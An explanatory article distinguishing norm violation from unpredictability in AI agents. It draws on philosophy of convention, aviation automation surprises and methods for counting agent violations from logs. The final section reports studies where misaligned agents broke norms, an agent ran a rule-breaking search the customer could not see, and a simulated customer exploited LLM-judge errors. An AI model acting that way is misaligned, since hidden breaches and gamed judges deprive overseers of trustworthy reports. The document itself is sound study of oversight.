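# Unpredictability and norm violation in AI agents that work beside people

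## What is the difference between breaking a norm and being unpredictable?

Norm violation and unpredictability are two ways an artificial agent can trouble the people who work beside it. An agent is a machine that chooses its own actions, such as an autopilot, a delivery robot, a driverless car, or a language model that can run programs or send email. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it senses. Engineers may have written that rule, or the agent may have learned it from data. The people nearby see the agent's actions but rarely its policy.

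A norm is a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. The group disapproves of or punishes breaches. An agent violates a norm when it acts against such a standard where the standard is in force. An agent is unpredictable when the people around it cannot foresee what it will do. The two often occur together, and "I didn't expect that of you" can express surprise, disapproval, or both. But neither implies the other, since a neighbour who parks across the gate every evening breaks a rule predictably, and a chess player can surprise the opponent at every move while following the rules of the game.

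### Four robots at a crossing

In a hypothetical warehouse, robots share the floor with carts that people drive. The only rule at crossings is that robots yield to carts. A robot may leave each crossing by any of four lanes, even though one has painted markings.

Robot A always yields and leaves by the marked lane. Robot B never yields. Robot C always yields, then takes one of the four lanes at random. Robot D yields unless its battery is low, in which case it drives straight through. Its battery is low at 10% of crossings, and only Robot D can tell when.

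A cart driver approaching one of these machines can ask whether it will yield and whether it should. For Robot A, the two answers are the same. A driver who knows Robot B well will correctly answer that it won't yield but should.

### Expecting that someone will, and holding that they ought to

Philosophers worked out this distinction for people, starting from the simpler case in which nobody has a duty to do anything. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis wanted to explain how groups come to act in a settled way without ever having agreed to. One of his examples is a winding two-lane road, where drivers care little whether they keep left or right as long as everyone keeps to the same side. Lewis called such situations coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination of choices would suit everyone.

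People usually coordinate by relying on past behaviour. Someone who has watched cars keep right expects the next car to keep right, and so has a reason to keep right too, which gives the next observer one more example to learn from. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Later versions add that some other regularity would have worked instead, and that all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

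That definition doesn't mention obligation. The expectation that keeps a convention going is a prediction of what others will do. Lewis did think that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against the preferences of everyone involved, and the others will respond with reproach or distrust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could keep one of Lewis's conventions going forever without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone who broke it. She also gave an example of a norm that people no longer expect others to follow. In some circles, a guest ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, though hardly anyone still does.

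The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made the two attitudes into separate parts of one definition. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it provided that two conditions hold:

- They have an empirical expectation, which is the belief that enough other people do follow the rule.
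- They have a normative expectation, which is the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps stand ready to punish them if they don't.

The "ought" in a normative expectation expresses an obligation, which Bicchieri distinguishes from prudence. When people say that a driver ought to keep right, they may mean only that a driver who keeps left is likely to die. But when they say that whoever cuts a cake ought to cut it equally, they mean that the cutter owes the others equal parts.

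An action can defy people's expectations without breaking a norm. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and everyone there expects everyone else to. A person who went out without one would surprise and puzzle others but would break no norm, because people wear coats to keep warm, whatever their neighbours do or think. The same is true of Robot C's choice of lane. A driver who expected the robot to take the marked lane and saw it take another guessed wrong, but has no grounds for complaint.

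Yielding, by contrast, is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Conventions arise where people's interests agree, and social norms arise where they conflict, so that each party could gain by letting the others conform. A robot that never stops makes more deliveries but slows the cart driver, who has to brake. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) distinguishes the two by whom a breach harms. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands mostly harms their own reputation, while someone who breaks a norm harms the rest of the group. This distinction works for greetings but seems weaker for traffic, where the driver who kept to the convention is in the collision too. Bicchieri also allows that two parties who depend on a shared signal may start to penalise even innocent mistakes. Because the distinction is not sharp, it is simplest to count a breach of either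 a norm or an established convention as a norm violation, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

Robot B's conduct falls short of the warehouse's standard for crossings, even though Robot B has no beliefs about what drivers think of it. One might object that a machine cannot violate a norm at all. Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, though reasonable to resent the seller who knew about the defect and kept quiet. Lewis held that a child who conforms without any reason for conforming is not a party to the convention. Both points can be true while Robot B still falls short of the standard, because they are about blame and membership. A driver with a grievance should take it to whoever deployed the robot.

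People bring norms to their dealings with robots. Malle, Fischer and colleagues observe in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that people answer a robot's greeting because answering is the correct thing to do. The paper treats trust in a robot as a set of expectations that it is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. A driver could trust Robot B completely to be reliable, since it does the same thing every time, without trusting it at all to be ethical.

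Some designers of AI agents now build in the distinction between breaking a norm and being unpredictable. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) puts agents based on language models into a simulated town with traffic signals. Before deciding whether to obey a rule, each agent scores its situation from 1 to 100 on several scales. The empirical score reflects the share of nearby agents obeying the rule at that moment, while the normative score is based on the agent's stored rules, its character description and the current scene. Among jaywalkers, the empirical score can drop while the normative score stays the same. Another score rates whether breaking the rule would be legitimate, which requires that obeying would cause real harm, that the breach is no larger than necessary, and that no permitted action would work as well. A norm violation can therefore be legitimate, for example when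 a fire blocks the only escape route.

### Predictable to whom?

Predictability is how well a given observer, with the information and time available, can foresee what an agent will do. Regularity is how little an agent's behaviour varies when its situation is the same, and it doesn't depend on the observer.

Robot D shows why the two need separate names. Its policy is deterministic, so it always does the same thing at the same crossing with the same battery charge. The driver in the cart can't see the charge, so to the driver Robot D seems to occasionally fail to stop for no reason. A technician who reads the battery level over the network could correctly predict whether it would stop at each crossing. The robot is equally regular in both cases, so how predictable it is depends on what the observer knows.

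Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, treat this effect mathematically. In their set-up a source moves between internal states and emits a symbol, 0 or 1, at each move. The observer sees the string of symbols, never the states, and has to estimate from the string alone how random the source is. Whatever structure the observer misses gets counted as randomness, so the source seems more random than it is. They list five general reasons why a process can look random, and a cart driver could meet all of them:

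- The driver may not know the rules that govern the robot.
- The robot may magnify tiny differences, as when a little glare on a camera tips a learned policy from stopping to going. Knowing the rules does little to help with this one.
- The driver may be watching the wrong thing, such as the robot's speed when the battery is what matters.
- The driver may have too few observations, or poor ones. A new employee has seen each robot cross perhaps twice.
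- The driver may have everything needed for a forecast except the time to work it out.

The last of these is now a research subject of its own. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds on a family of measures that tie randomness to the observer's computing power. One of them, time-bounded entropy, measures how much of a thing is random to an observer who can do only limited calculation. A person in a moving cart with a second or two to decide can do very little.

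Robot C is a different case from Robot D. Put it in the same situation repeatedly and its behaviour does vary. The technician with the network connection does no better than the driver, and each will guess the lane correctly about one time in four. (A purist could point out that software usually draws "random" numbers from a deterministic formula, so that someone who knew the formula's starting value could predict even this. For anyone at work in the warehouse it makes no difference.)

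The remedies also differ. A low-battery lamp would make Robot D predictable to every driver who knew what the lamp meant, but the robot would still break the rule at the same crossings. A turn indicator would make Robot C predictable in time for the driver to act, though its choice of lane would be as irregular as before. Regularity therefore neither guarantees predictability nor is required for it. It helps a great deal because it lets an observer learn from experience, but the observer must also be able to see what the behaviour depends on.

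In practice, drivers base their expectations on a mental model, a working picture of what the agent does and why, rather than on a tally of past crossings. Mental models of machines go wrong in characteristic ways. Malle and colleagues point out that people who hear a robot say "Hi, how are you?" tend to assume that it understands speech, because a person who could say that would also understand a reply. The robot may not understand any reply. *Expecting the Expected* (Berzuk, Simon and Young, 2025) offers designers a framework for analysing mismatches between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. Even a perfectly regular agent can surprise people for years if its looks or manner suggest the wrong model.

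For a driver who has worked with all four robots for some time, they fall into a table.

| | Drivers can foresee what it will do | Drivers cannot foresee what it will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the norm** | Robot A: always yields, always takes the marked lane | Robot C: always yields, then takes any of the four permitted lanes at random |
| **Breaks the norm** | Robot B: never yields | Robot D: fails to yield at the 10% of crossings where its battery is low |

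Robot C can be unpredictable and still belong in the top row because a rule about yielding leaves the choice of lane open. Lewis wrote that "no convention determines every detail of behavior"; a convention restricts what people do without removing all choice. Robot C yields as predictably as Robot A and is unpredictable only in what the rule leaves open.

The robot's policy alone does not determine any of the four positions. A driver on a first shift would put Robot B in the right-hand column, and the technician would put Robot D in the left. A robot's row can change too. If every other robot in the building takes the marked lane, and drivers come to rely on that when they steer, a convention has formed, and Robot C starts to violate it even though its program hasn't changed.

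### Why people confuse the two

On the first morning, a new driver knows nothing about any robot's policy but does know the rule that robots here yield, and so predicts that this one will yield. This is much easier than learning each robot's policy. People get through most of a day among strangers by making predictions like this, based on the local norms and the assumption that others follow them. The first violation is therefore nearly always a surprise, because the prediction was based on the norm that was broken.

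A robot can become predictable and still be breaking a norm. Suppose the driver allows for all the types of robot in the table but doesn't know which one is approaching, and it fails to yield. That rules out Robots A and C. Robot B was certain to do this and Robot D had one chance in ten, so if the driver thought them equally likely beforehand, Robot B is now ten times as likely as Robot D. After a second failure in a row it is a hundred times as likely, provided that low-battery crossings occur at random. By the tenth, the driver brakes well ahead of the crossing without thinking about it. The driver is hardly surprised any more, but the violation is the same as it was on the first morning, and the driver's opinion of it very likely is too. The philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes, hold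 that norms differ from other shared practices in making people accountable to one another. Accountability doesn't fade with repetition as surprise does.

Experience helps a driver less with Robot D. After a hundred crossings, the driver will know that it fails about one time in ten, but not whether it will fail the next time.

Besides being confused with unpredictability, norm violation can cause it. In the game-theoretic model in *The Rules We Live By*, a person who meets a stranger assigns some probability to the stranger being a norm follower, and lowers it after seeing the stranger defect. The person also becomes less certain of everything they had inferred from assuming that the stranger follows norms. A driver who has just watched a robot ignore the rule about crossings has some reason to wonder whether it will respect the speed limit or the walkway. One violation can make the robot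 harder to predict even in matters the violation didn't involve, at least until the driver has learned its habits.

People also make the opposite mistake. Bicchieri describes an ingrained human tendency to conclude that the usual way of doing things must be the right one. Drivers who have seen Robot A take the marked lane for months may come to feel that robots belong there, and resent Robot C for a choice that the rules allow. The same tendency could eventually help Robot B. If drivers give way to it for long enough, some may start to think it has a right to the crossing. Once enough of them think so, the norm has changed and Robot B no longer breaks it.

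## What did aviation learn from automation that surprised its crews?

An autopilot, like Robot D, is regular but hard to predict. It follows its program exactly, yet experienced pilots often fail to foresee what it will do. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) cites a 1980s survey of Boeing 757 pilots. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them.

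Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

### Modes, and how they change

An airliner's speed and height depend mainly on the angle of its nose (pitch) and the power of its engines (thrust). A flight mode is a setting that determines what the automation uses each of these for. In the Boeing 777's vertical speed mode, the autopilot adjusts pitch to hold a rate of descent, while the autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, holds the airspeed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot adjusts pitch to hold the airspeed, and thrust makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude the pilot has selected.

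Pilots choose modes on a panel or program a whole route into the flight management system, a computer that then works through a series of targets by itself. A few letters on each pilot's main display show which modes are active.

A mode error occurs when a pilot does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent on the same display, depending on its mode. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At 140 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who meant to set the angle but set the rate would therefore descend about four times as fast as intended.

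A simple device such as an early word processor changes mode only when the user changes it, but cockpit automation can also change mode without anyone asking for the new one. Some of these changes are routine, as when an aircraft reaches its target altitude and the automation switches from climbing to holding height. Others protect the aircraft. For example, if a Boeing 737 pilot sets a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation drops the chosen rate of climb and switches to a mode that maintains a safe speed.

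A pilot's own input can also have a side effect, which Sarter and Woods illustrate with a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle and the automation held the airspeed by lowering the nose. One of at least three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot did this, probably without realising how close it was to the earlier target. The aircraft descended steeply without power, and the crew discovered why only 10 seconds before it hit the ground short of the runway. Someone who knew all the ways into the mode and was watching the altitude closely could have predicted the mode change.

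### Why crews notice late

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew together their own studies, other surveys and incident reports. They found that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions converge:

- The automation acts on its own, without a command from the crew immediately beforehand.
- The crew's mental model of how the automation works in different situations has gaps.
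- The crew gets weak feedback about what the automation is doing and what it will do next.

The last two reinforce each other. Pilots don't watch the mode letters continuously. They look when they expect a change, and a pilot who doesn't know that a certain action changes the mode has no reason to check them after taking it. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." The information was in the cockpit, but the crew had to know when to look for it and work out what it implied.

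Crews therefore usually discover the misunderstanding when the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying past the point where it should have started down. By then they have lost the time since the mode changed or they made the wrong entry. One 737 crew in Sarter and Woods's collection of incidents had programmed a descent from 31,000 feet. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet, but they did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed starting point for the descent, the aircraft stayed level. While they worked out why, its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

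Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may correct for the imbalance without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of the correction it can apply. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter point out that a human colleague would have mentioned that holding the aircraft straight was getting harder. A simple alarm is a poor substitute, because designers tend to set its threshold too early or too late, and an alarm at every correction would become a nuisance.

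### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To test how well pilots could anticipate the automation, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew for about an hour with an instructor, who acted as both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around problem situations from their earlier surveys and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

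Fewer than six of the pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach. On seven other tasks, more than 14 of them fell short. Most of these involved predicting what the automation would do, or managing it when something unusual happened.

One scenario was an aborted takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle keeps pushing the engine levers towards takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step when they described what they would do. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

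The pilots did little better at leaving the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Only three could name all three ways, and seven knew none. When the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indications had disappeared.

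The pilots with line experience clearly outperformed the others on only three tasks. Experience teaches people about the situations they meet, and aborted takeoffs are rare. Experience also doesn't necessarily show people what they don't know. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The researchers deliberately chose difficult situations, and in several cases the pilots only described what they would do, so these failure rates do not estimate how often pilots make mistakes in service. The study does show that people can operate a deterministic machine competently for a thousand hours without being able to predict it outside its usual conditions.

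### How often it happens in service

For ordinary flights, the best figures come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*. They estimated that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year and, every one to three years, an event serious enough to report. The surprise led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning that the aircraft was somewhere it shouldn't have been or doing something it shouldn't have, in fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

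The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every hundred flights. The pilots volunteered and relied on memory, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

According to Woods and Sarter, few surprises do harm because pilots and airlines learn which features to avoid and pass on warnings such as "be careful, it can burn you." An accident also requires several other things to go wrong, such as fatigue, poor communication or an unfamiliar approach. Surprises do the most harm when the crew is busiest, because an unusual situation demands more attention to both the flight and the machine.

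### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. A captain new to the 777 was flying, an instructor was monitoring, and a third pilot was observing. The ground signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it, and the aircraft was soon too high.

The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), set out the main events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, gives further details from the full report:

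1. The pilot flying entered 3,000 feet as the selected altitude. This was the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing.
2. Wanting to descend faster, he selected flight level change mode. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation started a climb towards the selected altitude, raising the nose and increasing thrust.
3. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the engine levers back to idle and lowered the nose.
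4. Moving the levers by hand in that mode switched the autothrottle to another mode, called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots noticed.
5. At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly on target, but it was falling. The engines were still at idle.
6. At 114 knots, the instructor pushed the levers forward. The engines had too little time to respond, and the tail and main wheels struck the seawall in front of the runway.

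Three of the 291 passengers died.

The pilot flying told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected airspeed. The 777 could also engage the autothrottle automatically if the aircraft became too slow, but this feature did not work in HOLD. NTSB investigators quoted in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) said the instructor failed to notice the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying for at least 24. They explained that expectations guide where pilots look, and neither pilot expected to have to watch the speed.

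The crew nearly undid the mode change by accident. The 777 has two flight directors, which display steering guidance to the pilots. With the autopilot off, switching both off at the same time would have made the autothrottle control airspeed again. The crew switched them at slightly different moments, so one was always on. According to NTSB slides, the aircraft's manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

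Few people seem to have understood the gap in the protection. FlightGlobal reported that a test pilot from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not understood it on the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was "widely known at all."

The crew broke several rules in this accident, but the automation broke none. The pilot flying did not call out his mode selection, though doing so might have alerted the instructor. The crew also continued the landing below 500 feet, when their airline's rules required them to abandon it because the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines at idle. Lacagnina cites industry figures that crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to landing. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic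 speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, fatigue, and shortcomings in training and supervision.

### "Performed as designed"

An Asiana instructor who had warned trainees about the autothrottle called its behaviour an anomaly. FlightGlobal reported that NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt disagreed, because its designers had intended it to work that way.

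Manufacturers can use the same fact as a defence. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of trouble between crews and automation, the designers often replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically. After the Asiana investigation, Boeing strongly disputed that the complexity of its system had contributed to the crash, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*. Australian Aviation quoted a defence of the system that cited 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings across several aircraft models. Asiana blamed the design, arguing that inconsistent logic had disabled the low-speed protection and that the warning came too late for the crew to recover (AIN, 2014).

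Woods and Sarter reply to the designers that coordination can fail even when neither the equipment nor the crew is defective in any simple sense. Such a failure requires a person who has lost track of the machine's mode and a machine whose response depends on that mode. They also don't want to replace "pilot error" with "designer error", since such accidents have several causes, none sufficient alone.

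Their reply is stronger than the defence. A machine can perform as designed and still be unpredictable, because predictability depends on what the crew could foresee. The 55 million landings show that the system was rarely involved in disaster, which is important. But they include all the landings in which nobody encountered the gap in the speed protection, and any in which a crew encountered it and recovered. A more relevant number would be how often pilots who pulled the levers back in flight level change mode knew what would happen next.

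In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA for better training on the 777's autothrottle, a special review of how the aircraft controls airspeed, and standards for low-speed warnings suited to the phase of flight.

### Complacent pilots or confusing cockpits?

Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong on the human side. Parasuraman and Manzey's account focuses on complacency, in which a pilot trusts the automation too much, checks it too little and misses what it does. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's sensemaking account focuses on the situation. Pilots continually fit what they see to their current understanding, often with ambiguous information, and are surprised when the two no longer match. The first account suggests making pilots more resistant to complacency, while the second suggests preparing them for ambiguous situations and making the automation easier to understand.

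De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare the two models. They derived three predictions from each and checked them against the 180 surprises pilots described.

| | Complacency account | Sensemaking account | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust after a surprise** | May fall considerably after a single event | Need not fall | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale |
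| **Who noticed** | An alert or a colleague plays a large part | The pilot can notice unaided | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% had an alert; 5% heard from a colleague |
| **Main cause** | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation in that context | 63% named a system malfunction; 24% a wrong manual input; 19% a lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking account fits better on all three points. The result on trust counts against a model in which one bad experience makes pilots much more wary. The other two results are less convincing because a survey can only collect surprises that the pilot eventually noticed, and pilots may prefer to remember having caught the problem themselves, as de Boer and Dekker acknowledge.

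The paper's finding on causes depends on how it interprets the pilots' answers. It takes "system malfunction" to mean that the pilot misunderstood a working system, because certified equipment rarely fails. That is plausible, but the pilots reported a malfunction, and "lack of knowledge" was on the same list of causes.

They also report that too much trust accounted for only 12% of answers. That is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave, since they could give several, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. Too much trust was cited in 21% of events. The 19% for lack of knowledge also appears to be a share of events. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, however, pilots rated lack of knowledge as a somewhat more frequent cause.

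The simulator study is better evidence that gaps in knowledge matter, because it tested what pilots knew instead of asking them to diagnose themselves. But the two accounts are compatible. The Asiana pilots paid too little attention to their airspeed, as the complacency account would predict. They did so because they had a false belief about the autothrottle. If the belief had been true, checking the speed less often during a busy approach would have been reasonable. Telling pilots to be more vigilant would not correct the belief.

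### "Predictable and unambiguous"

Regulators have since made predictability a legal requirement for cockpit equipment. Section 25.1302 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers the equipment that crews use to fly large aircraft. Behaviour that matters to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous," and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The rule dates from May 2013, two months before the Asiana crash and long after Boeing designed the 777. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS 25.1302, and the FAA wrote its guidance to match EASA's.

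The FAA explains the standard in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). A trained crew should be able to know what the system is doing and why, and should have enough information to know what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. They don't need to know its computer code. The guidance is not mandatory, but it describes one accepted way for manufacturers to comply:

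- The design should be simple, and the current mode should always be on display.
- The crew should get a clear indication when the mode changes without a command.
- The steps for engaging or leaving a mode should not depend on which mode is active.
- Displays should show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next.
- The crew should be able to recognise that they need to act, choose a suitable action, take it and check the result. This includes taking manual control where conditions require it.

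Regulators used to accept designs known to cause errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate. The FAA now considers this approach often inappropriate. An indication alone is not enough either, as the 777's HOLD mode shows. The word "HOLD" appeared on the display, but a pilot with the wrong mental model could see it and not realize that nothing was controlling the airspeed.

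As of 6 August 2026, the rule's wording had not changed since 2013. It has no separate provision for systems that learn their behaviour from data, so a learned system that a crew uses in flight must meet the same standard as a programmed one. Part of the standard suits learned systems well, because the crew doesn't have to understand a system's internal logic if they can anticipate its behaviour. The guidance also calls for closer scrutiny of designs that are novel, complex or tightly connected to other equipment, and a learned system could easily be all three. The predictability requirement doesn't cover equipment that runs with little or no crew involvement, such as an electronic engine controller, and presumably wouldn't cover a learned version either.

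The FAA's advice is hard to apply to a learned system that shares control of the flight path with the crew. Much of the advice assumes a limited number of modes, which designers can name on a display and pilots can study, but a learned policy may have no such modes. Even a perfectly regular policy could fail the standard if the crew could not tell which small change in conditions would make it act differently.

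## What can be computed from an agent's record?

A robot or a language-model agent usually leaves a log of what it sensed, what it did and when. An assessor who has never met the people who work beside the agent can use that log alone to compute how often the agent broke a norm and how regular its behavior was.

### Counting violations

To measure norm violation, the assessor turns the norm into a test that each action passes or fails, runs the test on the whole log and counts the failures. The warehouse rule that a robot must stop if a cart is at the crossing is easy to write as a test. The violation rate is failures divided by the number of times the rule applied. It is 100% for Robot B, 10% for Robot D, and 0% for Robots A and C.

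A robot that never meets a cart has no recorded violations of a rule to yield to carts, but its log is no evidence that it would yield. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had this problem when they trained a language model to pose as a customer and probe a flight-booking agent for breaches of 20 rules. Over 90% of the agent's recorded operations were flight searches. It rarely booked anything, so several rules about bookings never applied.

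Their study also shows why an assessor needs the log as well as the conversation. In one exchange, the customer asked for a flight without naming a departure airport. The agent correctly asked for the airport, but it also broke a rule by running a search without it, and the customer could not have seen that search.

Some breaches matter more than others, so Mishra and colleagues gave each rule a severity weight of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The first breach of a rule in a conversation counted in full, the second counted half, and later ones didn't count. This discount suits an auditor who wants to find many different faults, because it keeps a rule that applies to every message from dominating the total. But it works badly for a cart driver. If the yielding rule has a weight of 2, Robots B and D both score 3 points after 100 crossings, even though D failed only about ten times. With every breach at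 full weight, B would score 200 and D about 20.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

Many workplace norms are unwritten, so an assessor has to infer them from what people do and object to before counting violations. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer norms this way. A model controls a newcomer to a small simulated community with a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot know them from its training. In one community, everyone must leave by the left door. In another, nobody may move on two turns in a row, and in a third, the correct door depends on the colour of a person's shirt. Each norm has a formula that classifies every move as permitted or not, so the researchers can score violations exactly.

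The test has two stages:

1. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands in a café among other agents. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see, and at least one of the others is an offender. The newcomer keeps a written guess about the norm and can revise it at each step.
2. The researchers freeze the final guess and run the newcomer through three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route would break the norm.

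An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without a violation, since an agent could avoid violations by standing still.

Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, succeeding in 55.3% of the café episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%, while none of the four smaller models exceeded 4%. The errands themselves were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. People reached 88% on half of the norms, but this figure takes the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the puzzles are solvable but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

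The models improved their guesses most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. It kept this guess while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and revised it only after receiving a sanction itself.

This suggests that a model would struggle to work out a community's norms from its logs. An assessor commits no violations of its own to learn from, so it would have only the evidence that these models used worst. It might also count innocent actions as breaches, because the real norm neither stated nor implied 43% of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses. Real workplaces are harder still, because an annoyed colleague may say nothing, whereas every breach in NormGym draws an immediate, public sanction.

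### Norms that people read differently

A written norm can still be ambiguous. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) told simulated fishing agents to "fish in ways that maintain healthy ecosystems" but set no catch limit, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a given catch broke the norm.

Such disagreements can hide behind good-looking figures. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked the same 30 agent runs for policy violations and agreed on 27 of them. Most runs contained no violation, however, so two people labelling at random, each at their usual rate, would have agreed on about 79%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

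kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.52.

Disagreement between people limits how precise any violation rate can be. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human raters agreed with one another on 88.9% of labels and with a language model on 86.7%, so the model was about as good a judge as another person. But a model with similar agreement can still produce a very different violation rate. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two models judged whether responses complied with documented cultural norms. Each model agreed with the people on about 86% of labels, yet the people found 59.0% of the responses compliant and the models only about 49%, because when they disagreed with people, the models were usually stricter.

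### Judges that make mistakes

Logs are often too long for people to read, so many assessors have a language model judge them. Ye and Steinhardt did this for agents that advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, and half of its agents were bad actors. Some were prompted to win at all costs. Others had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to their task.

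After each round, the judge (GPT-5 mini) read the norms and the agent's last three rounds of output, including its written reasoning. It scored the latest round 0 for no violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case or 1 for a clear violation. A single score of 1 in up to 15 rounds was enough to label the agent a violator. The label is crude because Robot D, which would have a 79% chance of at least one violation in 15 crossings, would usually get the same label as Robot B.

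Although instructed to comply, the agents with the bad training broke norms substantially more often than those with good training. The number of violators counted depended on the judge. Ye and Steinhardt also had a stronger model (GPT-5.4) judge the agents with a detailed rubric, and it agreed with the weaker judge on 81–89% of agents, depending on the setting. The weaker judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger one found. It labelled 55% of the 480 fishing agents as violators, while the stronger judge labelled 70%. Both judges were language models, so even the higher figure may be wrong.

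Other judges have been much less accurate. Mishra and colleagues used a model to check four of their 20 rules. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the model matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases. One of the simulated customers had learned in training to exploit these errors. The judge's count of bookings or changes made without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but an exact check of the logs confirmed none of them.

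Judges do better when the evidence is in one place. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that models agreed strongly with people about which files a coding agent had read, but did poorly at judging whether it had followed its instructions, a task that required tracing its actions through a long log. A consistent judge is also not necessarily accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on a second run 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

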